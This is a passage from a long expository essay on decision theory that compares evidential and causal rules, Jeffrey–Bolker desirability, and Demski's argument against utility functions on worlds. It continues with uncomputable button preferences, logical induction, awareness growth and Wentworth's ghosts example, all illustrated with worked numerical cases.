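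- opening only the first door is worth 0.51 × 1,000,000 = 510,000
- opening both is worth 0.49 × 1,010,000 + 0.51 × 10,000 = 500,000

Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest desirability, which here is opening one door. But the money is already in place, and opening both doors gets her $10,000 more whatever is behind the first. The philosopher David Lewis called the theory's recommendation an "irrational policy of managing the news".

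The contestant soon sees what was behind the door, but the same structure can arise when the agent never learns the fact. Suppose the woman's identical twin commanded the troops in the province where the massacre may have happened. The sisters lost touch long ago but think very much alike. The woman has caught an employee stealing, and dismissing him would be worth 1 to her. Dismissing him would also be some evidence that her sister was harsh as a commander, so her credence in the massacre is 0.12 if she dismisses him and 0.08 if she keeps him. Dismissing him then has desirability 1 − 12 = −11, and keeping him has desirability −8.

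Evidential decision theory therefore tells her to keep the thief. If she follows it, her choice does reveal something about the massacre, because she would keep him only if 0.04w were greater than 1, that is, if w were greater than 25. An agent who considers only what her acts can cause would dismiss him whatever w was.

Broome discusses a similar case in which twins choose between acting nicely and acting nastily towards each other. He thinks each should act nastily if she considers only her own interests, but that she would be right to be pleased to learn that she was going to act nicely, since her twin would probably do the same. The woman would likewise be right to be pleased to learn that she was going to be lenient. Her desirabilities correctly describe what she hopes for, even if they are a bad guide to what she should do about the employee.

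Some defenders of evidential decision theory deny that the act brings any such news. They argue that by the time she decides, she can feel how harsh she is inclined to be, and has already learned from this feeling whatever she could learn about her sister from her decision. Her credence is then the same for both acts, so she should dismiss the employee. Gallow accepts that this will sometimes happen, but people don't always know their own inclinations or how these will lead them to choose. They also sometimes choose without reflecting, and the theory still has to determine whether such a choice was rational.

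Under the evidential rule, she can prefer to avoid free information. Suppose a reliable report on the province is lying unopened on her desk. If she reads it, she will know what happened, so her treatment of the employee will give her no further evidence about it, and she will dismiss him. If dismissing him after reading the report is still a sign of harshness, reading it is worth −11 to her now. If it is no sign at all, reading is worth 1 − 10 = −9. Both are worse than leaving the report shut and keeping him, which is worth −8. She avoids the report because she wants her leniency to remain good evidence about a massacre that she can't affect, not because she wants to protect her peace of mind.

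Lewis said that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but they support the charge with a new case. They don't think Newcomb's problem supports it, because other decision theories also recommend opening one door but don't recommend burying one's head in the sand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

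By contrast, Ahmed and Salow (2017) argue in *Don't look now* that Good's Theorem may be false, and that the right advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. On their view, looking is rational only as a way to do that. The woman has a reason to look at the photographers' pictures, because she would send help if they showed graves. She has no such reason to open the report, because she would dismiss the employee whatever it said.

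### Adding causes to the Jeffrey–Bolker framework

One can keep the Jeffrey–Bolker account of value and change only the rule for choosing. In the following formulas, K ranges over the ways things might be in matters that the agent's act doesn't affect. The desirability of an act is

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) V(K and A),

while causal decision theory, in Skyrms's version, uses

U(A) = Σ P(K) V(K and A).

The only difference is that the act doesn't count as evidence about K in the second formula. If the woman thinks she is equally likely to dismiss or keep the employee, her overall credence in the massacre is 0.1. Dismissing him then scores 1 − 10 = −9 and keeping him scores −10. If she became more confident that she would dismiss him, both scores would fall, but dismissing him would still score 1 higher.

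Isaacs and Levinstein explain why the first formula can also seem natural. To judge how things will be if she dismisses him, she should consider only the worlds where she does, and in those worlds the chance of a massacre is 0.12.

Joyce describes the two rules as two ways of supposing that she dismisses him. She can suppose it as news, which changes her beliefs about her sister, or as a change in what she does, which leaves the past as it was. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, he extends Bolker's theorem to preferences under a supposition, and either rule follows once we specify the kind of supposition. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had instead built causal decision theory on Savage's theorem by adding conditions, such as that the agent is certain the states don't depend on what she does. Joyce prefers to start from Bolker because Savage's theorem requires constant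 acts. He concludes that evidential and causal decision theorists agree about value and disagree only about the perspective from which to evaluate acts.

In the woman's case, both rules use the same −100 for a massacre she never hears about. But her desirabilities don't settle which matters belong in K, so the causal rule also needs her beliefs about what she can influence. If she thought praying today could have protected those villagers ten years ago, she would not put the massacre in K, and praying would be the right choice under causal decision theory.

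## The button that may never be pressed: does utility need worlds to be a function of?

For the woman with the aid budget, "there was a massacre" has desirability −100. This number could be basic, or it could be an average of the utilities of all the complete possible worlds in which a massacre happened. The Jeffrey–Bolker formulas work the same either way. But if the number is an average, she needs a utility for whole worlds before she can value anything else, and Wentworth's question about the inputs of that function applies again.

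In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues that she can do without such a function. He opposes a view he calls reductive utility, which makes three claims:

1. An agent's beliefs are about which physical configuration the universe is in. A list of basic facts, such as the position and momentum of every particle, determines everything else.
2. Her preferences come from a utility function that assigns a number to each of these configurations, or worlds.
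3. A computer program could calculate that function.

Demski had met this view only in conversation, and he admits he might be attacking a straw man. The first two claims are already demanding. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, her utility function has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. She also can't be uncertain about moral facts, except those that follow from physical facts.

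The case for the third claim is that she has to use the function in her calculations, so she must be able to calculate it. Yet people often pursue goals they can't evaluate. A general can't calculate his side's chance of victory from everything he knows, but he can tell that capturing a bridge would raise it. When a commenter made this point, Demski replied that rough estimates may still depend on exact ones. A program that plays Go learns to estimate the value of unfinished positions from finished games, where it has to be able to compute who won.

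### A preference that no program can calculate

In Demski's example, a history of the world is worth 10 to an agent if she ever presses a certain button and −10 if she never does. We can write a history as an endless row of digits, with 1 for each day she presses the button and 0 for every other day. Given the row 0001000…, a program can read four digits and print 10.

A program calculates a function of endless rows if, for any row and any margin of error, it eventually stops and prints a number within that margin of the right answer. The right answer for the row of all zeros is −10, so with a margin of 1 the program must print a number between −11 and −9. It must do so after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. If the next digit were 1 instead, the program would read the same thousand digits and print the same number, but the right answer would be 10. Every program fails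 in this way, because the press could come after the last digit it reads.

The calculation would be possible if delay lowered the value of a press enough. Suppose pressing the button on day t were worth 10 × 0.9^t and never pressing it were worth 0. After 21 zeros the program could stop and print 0, since any later press would be worth less than 1. The third claim therefore requires that what happens late enough makes little difference. It excludes the preferences in the button example, and those of anyone who wants humanity never to die out and cares as much about distant centuries as about this one. If the agent were certain that the button would fall apart after a hundred years, the program could read all 36,525 digits and finish the calculation.

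A defender of reductive utility may be glad to exclude such preferences, because they lead to paradoxes. One commenter objected that a goal being easier to pursue is no evidence that one has that goal. Another replied that a person's utilities depend on the judgements she would make, and that a brain can't make uncomputable judgements. The button is a difficult case for this reply, because a person can quickly judge that she would rather press it some day than never. She runs into difficulty only when she has to evaluate infinite sequences of digits.

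One could also describe the histories differently, by adding a digit at the front that is 1 if she ever presses the button and 0 if she doesn't. A program would then need to read only that digit. Demski objects that the new notation contains a row that describes no possible history. The row is a 1 followed by zeros forever, which would mean that she presses the button at some time but not on any day. And someone who thinks particle positions are the basic facts has no reason to accept the extra digit as one of them.

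Another commenter proposed having only two worlds, one in which she presses the button and one in which she never does. Demski replied that she needs a finer model, because she can observe only whether she has pressed it so far. Accepting the proposal also means accepting much of Demski's case, because a function whose inputs are "she presses it some day" and "she never presses it" is already a function of propositions.

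### Estimating the value day by day

Demski's alternative follows Jeffrey and Bolker. In it, a world would be a proposition specific enough to settle every other proposition, but Bolker's atomless algebra contains no such proposition. Utility and expected utility are also no longer distinct, because every desirability is already an estimate. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

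Suppose the agent's credence that she will never press the button is 1/2. She divides the other half among the days, giving 1/4 to the first, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on. After three days without a press, the first three possibilities are gone. A later press still has 1/16 and "never" still has 1/2, so the chance that she ever presses it is

(1/16) / (1/16 + 1/2) = 1/9,

and the desirability of her situation is 1/9 × 10 + 8/9 × (−10) = −7.8.

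| Days without a press | Chance that she ever presses it | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Simple arithmetic is enough to produce this table, but no program can calculate the utility of an endless row. The agent needs only a credence that she will press the button and a rule for revising it, without ever having to find out whether she will.

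An agent with these numbers would press the button at once, because that would raise the desirability from 0 to 10. She would also press it if pressing were only slightly more desirable than never pressing, so we learn little from her choice about how much she cares. If a neighbour has the button instead, the agent described by the table can only watch. She could bet that the button will be pressed and collect when it is, but she could never collect on a bet that it will never be pressed.

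Savage's framework can state this preference too, with "a press on some day" and "no press ever" as the consequences. The difficulty arises only if consequences have to be complete physical histories. Demski worries that a consequence in Savage's framework must include everything the agent cares about, so the agent has to either imagine enormously detailed outcomes or work with small worlds. An agent who uses small worlds needs some way to extend them and keep them consistent with one another. Demski thinks the resulting theory would look much like Jeffrey and Bolker's.

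### A button connected to a random program

The table depends on convenient credences. The reviewer who objected that the framework offers only a hint of a solution to the problem of ontology also gave an example with less convenient credences. That reviewer was apparently Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who won a prize for reviewing the post in the *2020 Review* of the internet forum LessWrong.

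In her example, a machine flips a fair coin to choose each binary digit of a computer program, then runs the program. If the program halts after n steps, the machine presses the button on day n. The chance of a press on any given day is easy to calculate. For day 3, one can try all eight sequences of three flips, because a program that halts after three steps has read at most three digits.

The chance that the machine ever presses the button is the chance that a random program halts. Mathematicians call this number Chaitin's constant, and no program can calculate it to arbitrary accuracy. If someone knew that it lay between 13/16 and 14/16, she could run all possible programs side by side until the total probability of those that had halted reached 13/16. If a program four digits long, which has probability 1/16, were still running, it could never halt, because that would bring the total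 to at least 14/16. With a more accurate value, she could determine whether longer programs halt in the same way. So a method for calculating the constant would also determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

If the constant is c, the desirability of having the machine is 10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10. With c between 13/16 and 14/16, it is between 6.25 and 7.5. The agent can keep raising the lower limit by running programs for longer, but she has no general method for bringing the upper limit down to meet it. She can't calculate the value of the proposition she cares about, even though the proposition is simple and her credences about each day are computable.

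Attaching value to propositions is therefore not enough to make it computable. Kosoy asks how often an agent will have an uncomputable utility function and yet be able to calculate all the expectations it needs. She also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable ones first. The table still shows that such cases exist, but her example shows that Demski needs an account of agents that can't calculate their own expectations exactly.

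### Expectations as market prices

Demski's account relies on logical induction, a method that alignment researchers published in 2016 for assigning credences to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In an imaginary market, computer programs called traders buy and sell bets on these claims, and the prices serve as credences. The agent may revise her prices however she likes, as long as no trader can easily exploit them with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the trader a profit.

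Demski would let the market trade shares in utility as well. Suppose a share pays its owner however much utility there turns out to be. If she presses the button, the share is worth 10, and if she never does, it is worth −10. Her credence in a press is 1/2, so the share should cost 0, but suppose she prices it at 3. A trader can then make four deals with her:

- He sells her a share for 3.
- He agrees to buy one back for 10 if she ever presses the button.
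- He agrees to take one back if she never does, and she pays him 10 to do so.
- For 10, he buys a bet that pays 20 if she ever presses the button.

The shares cancel out whether or not she presses the button. If she does, he gets 3 − 10 − 10 + 20 = 3, and if she never does, he gets 3 + 10 − 10 = 3. His profit doesn't depend on how much utility there turns out to be, so the market can penalise her mistake even though nobody will ever observe the utility. Demski compares shares that never pay out to collector's items, which still have a price.

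This gives her a reason to average her desirabilities as the Jeffrey–Bolker theory requires, but it doesn't ensure that she is right about the button. Suppose that pressing it on the first day is worth 10, on the second day 11, on the third 11.5, and so on towards 12, while never pressing it is still worth −10. There is no best day to press it, since the next day is always better. Demski would ask only that she keep her loss small. If she presses it on the eighth day, for example, her loss is 1/64, measured from the limit of 12.

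But she may never press the button, because she will keep waiting if she is confident enough each day that she will press it soon. An agent who revised her credences as in the table would avoid this, because her confidence that she would ever press it would decline with every day of waiting. Logical induction does not guarantee such a decline for claims that no program can settle. Demski accepts that an agent of this kind could procrastinate forever while its beliefs remained coherent, and he wonders how people could give it feedback that would prevent the mistake. Kosoy remained unconvinced that logical induction solves these problems, and Demski's post does not contain the proofs needed to answer her.

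### Making worlds out of propositions

Demski later told a reader who couldn't recall why computability mattered that he had secretly wanted to make three separate points. The first two were that one can define beliefs on events without worlds, and that one can do the same for utility. The third was that an uncomputable utility function seems strange if utility is defined on worlds, but much less strange if the function is only what would justify a coherent set of expectations about events. He admitted that combining these points had produced "a false dichotomy".

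One can give up physical configurations and still keep worlds. The mathematician Marshall Stone showed in the 1930s that every Boolean algebra has the same structure as a collection of sets of points. A point is a list that contains, for every proposition in the algebra, either that proposition or its negation, and any finite number of propositions on the list can all be true together. Each proposition corresponds to the set of points that contain it. For example, combining "the oak is sound" and "the oak comes into leaf in April" using "and", "or" and "not" gives sixteen propositions, which correspond to the sixteen sets that can be formed from four points.

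In the button case, let the algebra contain "she presses it on day 1", "she presses it on day 2" and so on, together with "she never presses it" and everything one can build from these in finitely many steps. Assume that she presses it at most once. There is then a point for each day, a point for "never", and one more point, which contains "she presses it some day" but also contains, for each day, the proposition that she doesn't press it that day. This counts as a point because any finite number of its propositions could be true together, as she might press the button on a day that none of them rules out. It corresponds to the impossible row in the revised notation, the 1 followed by zeros forever.

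The credences in the table give this extra point no probability, since the days account for the whole chance of a press. But an agent could give 0.5 to "never", 0.3 to all the days together and 0.2 to the extra point. Her credences would still add up correctly for any finite number of propositions. As days passed without a press, her credence that she will ever press the button would fall towards 0.2/0.7 = 2/7 but never below it, and her desirability would settle at about −4.3. Demski compares the coherent procrastinator's belief to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which obey the rules of arithmetic but come after all the ordinary ones.

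Bolker's continuity axiom rules this agent out. The propositions "no press in the first n days" approach "she never presses it", which is worth −10, so the axiom requires their desirabilities to approach −10, and in the table they do. The button preference therefore satisfies continuity in Bolker's sense, even though its jump from −10 to 10 means that no program can calculate the utility of a row.

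### Desirability as an average over points

One can also assign utilities to the points if Bolker's conditions hold: the algebra is complete and atomless, the ranking satisfies his axioms, and every proposition except the impossible one has positive credence. His theorem then supplies P, which is credence, and m, which is credence times desirability. The rest of the derivation takes four steps.

1. Because of continuity, P and m add up over infinitely many incompatible propositions as well as over finitely many.
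2. We can therefore transfer them to the points. If a set of points corresponds to the proposition A, it gets the probability P(A) and the weight m(A).
3. No set of points with zero probability has any weight in m. This is the condition for the Radon–Nikodym theorem, a standard result about measures, which says that there is a function u on the points such that m(A) is the integral of u over A with respect to P.
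4. Dividing by P(A) gives

V(A) = m(A) / P(A) = (1 / P(A)) ∫_A u dP = E[u | A].

The desirability of A is thus the expectation of u given A, which is the average of u over the points where A is true, weighted by their probability. The small algebra for the button doesn't meet Bolker's conditions, but the formula works there too. Let u be 10 at the point for each day and −10 at the point for "never". The average over the points with no press in the first three days is then (10/16 − 10/2) / (9/16) = −7.8, as before. The value of u at the extra point can be anything, because that point has probability zero.

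Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, treats rankings by the expected value of a function as the standard example and asks what else is possible. Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, had named the kind of function in question, one that behaves like m divided by P. The talk shows what the impartiality axiom contributes. If a ranking only has to satisfy averaging, one can represent it by a different measure for each level of desirability x, and the desirability of A is the level at which the measure of A is zero. Impartiality is equivalent to the requirement that all these measures have the form

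x P(A) − m(A)

for a single P and a single m. For "no press in the first three days", P is 0.5625 and m is −4.375, so the expression is zero when x is −7.8. Without impartiality, there need not be one set of credences over which to average.

Bolker called the axiom a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". This weakens the contrast with Savage a little. The agent doesn't have to rank impossible acts, but for her desirabilities to be averages of a function on points, her preferences must satisfy an axiom that partly replaces Savage's gambles.

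Quantum mechanics may be a setting without worlds. Subspaces of a Hilbert space take the place of sets of possibilities, and they don't form a Boolean algebra. In general, one can't consistently assign truth values to all the corresponding propositions at once, so Stone's construction of worlds isn't available. The averaging rule for expected values still holds. Bolker had hoped in the 1960s to prove his theorems for this kind of logic, and in 1998 he was still asking whether it had a decision theory.

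### What the agent no longer has to evaluate

For Boolean propositions, doing without worlds doesn't allow any new preferences, because every ranking that meets Bolker's conditions is also a ranking by the average of some utility function on points. That function isn't unique, since the even-odds husband and the optimistic husband rank all propositions alike but have different credences and different utilities at the points.

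The agent benefits because she never has to evaluate a point. In an atomless algebra, each point is an endless list, and no finite part of it distinguishes it from all the others. Stone's general proof gives no method for constructing one. A mathematician can derive the function u from the agent's desirabilities, but she needn't be able to calculate it. Demski suspected, though he said he hadn't shown it in detail, that computable agents can therefore have a wider range of values in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework than if they had to calculate a utility for each world. The button example supports his suspicion, since an agent can calculate every number in the table but not the utility of an endless row.

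The points also involve particles only if the agent's propositions do. Each of the oak owner's points contains either "the oak is sound" or its negation, so her utility function can depend on the tree's soundness directly, without a way to detect it from quarks. This is a good reply to reductive utility, but the utility of Wentworth's agent isn't reductive. It is a function of the variables in the agent's own model, and a complete assignment of values to those variables is very much like one of Stone's points. So the Jeffrey–Bolker agent and Wentworth's agent are in a similar position. The botanist who wants to help the owner could have a complete list of her points and their utilities, with "the oak is sound" in half of them, and still not learn from it which condition of the wood makes that proposition true.

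## An orange and a ghost: one agent whose concepts change

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025, revised in 2026), London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who quarrel over an orange. Each wants all of it, and the fairest deal they can think of is half each. Then they notice that the arborist only wants the seeds and the baker only wants the rind, so both can have all they want. They began by ranking shares of the orange, and they end by ranking shares of the seeds and shares of the rind.

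London and Mohseni compare the two deals using John Nash's bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains. If the whole orange is worth 1 to each party, splitting it in half gives each 0.5. If one takes the seeds and the other takes the rind, each gets 1. If each also cared a little about the other part, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each would get 0.8. According to their theorem, both parties can expect to gain whenever their weights might turn out to differ. The proof assumes that nobody loses under Nash's solution when more deals become possible. That isn't true in general, so this step needs a better argument.

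### Refining before choosing

The result for a single agent doesn't depend on that step. Suppose the baker's algebra contains "I take the orange" but doesn't distinguish baking with the rind from eating the flesh. Refinement splits this proposition into "I take the orange and bake with the rind" and "I take the orange and eat it". The original proposition remains in the algebra as the "or" of the two.

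Before the split, taking the orange is worth 5 to her. She suspects that some distinction she hasn't drawn might matter. She can't say what it is, but she can have credences about the values it would produce. She thinks the two finer options are as likely to be worth 9 and 1 as to be worth 5 each.

London and Mohseni require these expectations to satisfy a reflection principle: the present value of an act must equal its expected value after refinement. If v₁ and v₂ are the values of the finer acts, and q is her credence that she would perform the first one if she took the orange, then

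V(A) = E[q v₁ + (1 − q) v₂].

With q at 1/2, the orange is worth 5 on average whether it splits into 9 and 1 or into 5 and 5, so the principle holds. But if she refines first, she can choose the better part. She then expects 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, which is 2 more than she expects if she takes the orange without refining.

By the theorem, refining the currently best act first always has a higher expected value, provided that the reflection principle holds, that both finer acts have positive credence, and that there is some chance they will differ in value. This is because the larger of two different numbers is greater than their average. But refinement takes time and effort. Suppose the time and effort of each round reduce value by 0.5, and successive rounds would bring expected gains of 2, 1 and 0.4. The baker should stop after two rounds, with a net gain of 2.

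London and Mohseni present the theorem as an extension of the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, and their measure of value behaves like Jeffrey's desirability. The proof averages the values of the finer acts, weighted by the baker's credences in them, as Jeffrey's formula does. So the baker must have credences about what she will do, which Spohn thought no deliberating agent could have. If she thought she was three times as likely to use the rind as not, an orange that split into 9 and 1 would be worth 7 to her rather than 5.

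The scores in causal decision theory don't always average in this way. Suppose an agent's twin has already hidden a prize worth 10 in one of two cupboards, choosing the one the twin expected the agent to open. The twin's guess is right with probability 0.9, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to open either cupboard. By Jeffrey's measure, "I open a cupboard", "I open the left one" and "I open the right one" are all worth 9. By the causal measure, the first is worth 9 but each of the others is worth 5, because the choice between them no longer counts as evidence of where the prize is. The undivided act scores higher than both of its parts, so the reflection principle fails and the proof doesn't apply.

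The theorem also assumes that the agent can choose between the finer propositions, which the man whose friend vanished can't do. Suppose he realises that "the friend lives happily", which is worth 10 to him, covers two equally likely cases: the friend is happy and remembers him, which is worth 14, or is happy and has forgotten him, which is worth 6. The average is still 10, and he gains nothing, because he can't bring about the better case. He does now have a clearer answer for the social worker who finds the friend calm, healthy and without his memories. But this split is correct only if a contented man with no memory of his past counts as living happily in the original sense. If he doesn't, the case belongs under "the friend does not live happily", and the man would never have found it by refining the first proposition.

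### Growing awareness

Philosophers and economists call such changes awareness growth. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she can take it into account without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Most people are unaware of a great deal in this sense. Bradley thinks standard Bayesian theory is essentially correct for agents who are aware of every relevant possibility and have precise opinions about all of them, but he doesn't think rationality requires anyone to be like that.

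An atomless algebra can leave room for awareness growth, even though every proposition in it already divides without end. The baker could divide "I take the orange" forever according to where a wheel of fortune stops without separating the rind from the flesh, the one distinction that matters to her.

De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism suits such cases well, because becoming more aware means becoming able to tell more things apart. Many others think the theory needs amending because it could handle awareness growth only with catch-all propositions such as "something happens that I haven't thought of", which they consider defective.

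Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010) develops a theory of growing awareness in terms of states, acts and consequences. It defines a state by which consequence each available act would have. Two acts and two consequences therefore give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9. If she discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two.

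Suppose the baker has credence 0.8 that using the orange would give her a good cake and 0.2 that it would give her a bad one. She then discovers that some people are allergic to citrus, and gives credence 0.1 to a new possibility, a cake that makes a guest ill. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, her old credences shrink in proportion, to 0.72 and 0.18, so a good cake remains four times as likely as a bad one. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because ordinary Bayesian learning removes possibilities and raises the credences of those that remain. Bradley accepts the same rule for possibilities the agent had not considered at all. When the agent only splits an old possibility, her credence in the whole should stay the same.

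The rule seems wrong when the discovery is evidence. Suppose the arborist has credence 0.8 that he can grow a tree from the orange. A label on the crate makes him think of seedless varieties for the first time. He has only split the old possibility that no tree will grow, so under the rule his credence stays at 0.8. But the label is also evidence that this orange has no seeds. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) handles such cases by having the agent first add the new possibilities without changing the relative probabilities of the old ones, and then revise all his credences in light of what he has learned.

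*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* argues, more fundamentally, that no plausible restriction of Bradley's rule gives the right results, and that we need to consider how an agent is disposed to treat propositions she isn't yet aware of. Even without the label, the arborist might have lowered his credence as soon as someone mentioned seedless oranges, because he would have realised what he had overlooked.

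These rules are about credences. In Karni and Vierø's theory, the old consequences keep their utilities when awareness grows. If "I have the orange" is a consequence with utility 5, it still has utility 5 after the agent discovers new acts and consequences. But what London and Mohseni's baker treated as one outcome becomes two, each with its own value. London and Mohseni say that results like theirs still have to be developed for Savage's framework. It would be natural to replace the old consequence with two finer ones, but under the rectangular field assumption the baker would then have to rank every new function that yields either of them.

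### Values the agent expects to have

*Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson 2022) does apply reflection to the values in a decision table. It responds to the philosopher Laurie Paul, who argues that principles of rational choice can't guide decisions such as whether to become a parent, because only parents know what the experience is like. Steele and Stefánsson reply that a prospective parent can list the possibilities she knows about and add a catch-all for the rest. She might later discover a kind of tiredness she had never imagined, or realise that how much she enjoys her child's company depends on how sociable the child is.

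Her preferences can reveal how she values the catch-all. Suppose the possibilities she can list have a total credence of 0.9, and becoming a parent is better by 2 on average if one of them is true. If she nevertheless considers parenthood worse by 1 overall, its disadvantage in the catch-all must be 28, because 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 28 = −1. This calculation doesn't explain why she should value it that way. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she ask how someone exactly like her, but more aware, would judge the outcome. If she isn't sure, she should average over the judgements she might come to:

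v(outcome) = Σ P(v⁺) v⁺(outcome).

Here v is her present value function, and v⁺ ranges over those she might have later. The formula applies only if she is certain that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change for the worse. She must also expect her credences in the listed possibilities and the catch-all to stay the same, and be indifferent about which values she ends up with.

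The formula averages values from different times, so those values need a common scale. In Savage's theory, two outcomes that differ in value and keep their values throughout would be enough to fix the zero and the unit. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, she would need three such outcomes, because preferences there also allow the transformation that separated the optimistic husband from the even-odds husband. An observer who knows only her rankings before and after can't tell whether she has obeyed the principle.

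### Values that are not yet precise

A more basic difficulty is that there may be no present value for the principle to constrain. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, criticises economists who try to recover the consistent preferences behind people's inconsistent choices and use them to measure welfare. One of the examples is a choice between three flats:

- Flat C is small and close to nature, with a medium commute.
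- Flat D is medium-sized and far from nature, with a short commute.
- Flat E is large and at a medium distance from nature, with a long commute.

Someone might prefer D to C because it is bigger and has a shorter commute, E to D because it is bigger and closer to nature, and C to E because it is closer to nature and has a shorter commute. These preferences form a cycle, so expected utility theory requires her to give up at least one of them, but perhaps neither the theory nor her desires determine which.

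Vague desires cause a similar problem. If she wants a tasteful flat, replacing one ornate golden door handle can't make the difference between tasteful and tacky, but enough such changes can. To have consistent preferences, she must draw a line between the two, and her original desire doesn't determine where. Thoma concludes that even if people ought to have precise preferences, it doesn't follow that we can measure their welfare precisely before they have formed them. Until then, what is good for them by their own standards may be indeterminate.

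Thoma is writing about welfare economics, but the argument also applies to the baker. Suppose she has never settled how much flavour matters to her compared with cost, so any value for the orange between 3 and 7 would fit her attitudes. After some thought, she values baking with the rind at 9 and eating the flesh at 1. We can't infer from this that the orange had been worth 5 to her all along, because she may have made up her mind about flavour rather than discovered a value she already had.

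Steele and Stefánsson note that, strictly speaking, an agent's present evaluation of an outcome, supposing she will come to value it in a certain way, should be neither more nor less positive than that later evaluation. An undefined evaluation meets this condition, but London and Mohseni's theorem requires an equation, and therefore a definite value.

Part of the theorem still holds if the reflection principle holds for each precise set of values that would fit the baker's attitudes. On every such set, the better part of the orange is worth at least as much as the average of the two parts, so she can't expect to lose by refining first if refining does not itself make her worse off. But how much she can expect to gain may be indeterminate. If the expected gain is 2 on one set and 0.5 on another, and refining itself makes her worse off by 1, it is indeterminate whether she should refine.

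Another of London and Mohseni's results applies to an agent who can't weigh her values against each other. Suppose telling a patient the truth scores 8 for honesty and 3 for compassion, while staying silent scores 2 and 6. Which is better depends on how much weight she gives each value. But there may be two equally likely ways of telling the truth. Telling it bluntly scores 7 and −1, and telling it gently scores 9 and 7, which average to the original 8 and 3. Telling the truth gently scores highest for both honesty and compassion, so she can choose it without deciding how to weigh them. London and Mohseni prove only that refinement has some chance of revealing such an option, provided the agent's expectations allow for one.

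### When there are no ghosts

Refining a concept keeps the old proposition and adds parts to it. A concept can also turn out to apply to nothing. Wentworth imagines someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and for whom believing it is not enough. What should an AI that serves this person do if there are no ghosts? Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* works through several readings of the example, each harder than the last.

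On the simplest reading, there is no problem if ghosts don't exist, because then no ghost is unhappy and nobody has to do anything for them. This satisfies a man who only wants no ghost to suffer, but not a woman who hoped that her dead grandmother was happy. He values the proposition "no ghost is unhappy", which is true in a world without ghosts, while she values "my grandmother's ghost is happy", which is false there. Both frameworks can represent this difference, as long as the person gives some credence to each possibility.

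Demski then supposes that a belief in ancestral ghosts supports most of a person's morality. She and nearly everyone she knows try to make their ancestors happy, and they explain in those terms why honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives matter. We can add numbers by imagining two sisters who each have credence 0.9 that the ghosts exist. Both think that the ghosts, if they exist, have a 0.8 chance of being happy if she tells the truth and a 0.3 chance if she lies. Happy ghosts are worth 10 to each sister and unhappy ghosts −10, and one particular lie would bring either sister a profit worth 2. The older sister also values honesty for its own sake, at 3.

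| Sister and act | Ghosts exist | No ghosts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, tells the truth | 9 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Older, lies | −2 | 2 | −1.6 |
| Younger, tells the truth | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Younger, lies | −2 | 2 | −1.6 |

Both sisters tell the truth, and both give the same explanation. When they learn that there are no ghosts, only the third column matters. The older sister keeps telling the truth, because 3 is more than 2, and the younger one starts to lie. Nobody could have predicted this from their earlier choices in cases like this one, but you could have found out by asking each sister whether she would rather tell the truth or lie if there were no ghosts.

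In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent who learns the proposition N gives each act A the desirability that "A and N" had before. Her conduct in a world without ghosts therefore rests on preferences she already had about such a world, and the desirability of the ghosts' happiness plays no part. That desirability stays at 10 as her credence in ghosts falls, provided the credence is above zero. While the younger sister tells the truth, her credence that the ghosts exist and are happy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the product of credence and desirability is 7.2. If her credence in ghosts fell to 0.01, her credence that they exist and are happy would be 0.008 and the product would be 0.08, so the desirability would still be 0.08/0.008 = 10. When her credence reaches zero, the quotient is 0/0, which is undefined, and Austerity removes the ghosts from her ranking. She then can't say in this framework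 that it would have been good if they had existed, just as the man who stayed at home couldn't express his regret.

In Savage's framework, the states in which ghosts exist become null. *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø 2020) defines a state as null if changing an act's outcome in that state never affects how the agent ranks the act. So if the ghosts' happiness is part of the state, she becomes indifferent between all acts given that ghosts exist.

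But if "my ancestors are happy" is a consequence, it keeps its utility, because its constant act yields happy ancestors even in states with no ghosts. The younger sister can therefore still prefer happy ancestors to unhappy ones. Her preference doesn't affect what she does, since she doesn't think any act open to her could produce either. Savage's framework can still represent this value once she believes there are no ghosts, but only by using the impossible acts that Jeffrey and Bolker wanted to avoid.

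Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø extend reverse Bayesianism to discoveries that make old possibilities null. Their example is the aether, a substance physicists once thought filled empty space. The Michelson–Morley experiment failed to find any sign of it and eventually led physicists to revise their whole picture of the physical world. On the extended rule, old possibilities that survive a discovery keep their relative probabilities, and old consequences keep their utilities. Like the younger sister's, an agent's preference between two acts can reverse if the acts had different consequences in possibilities she has since given up.

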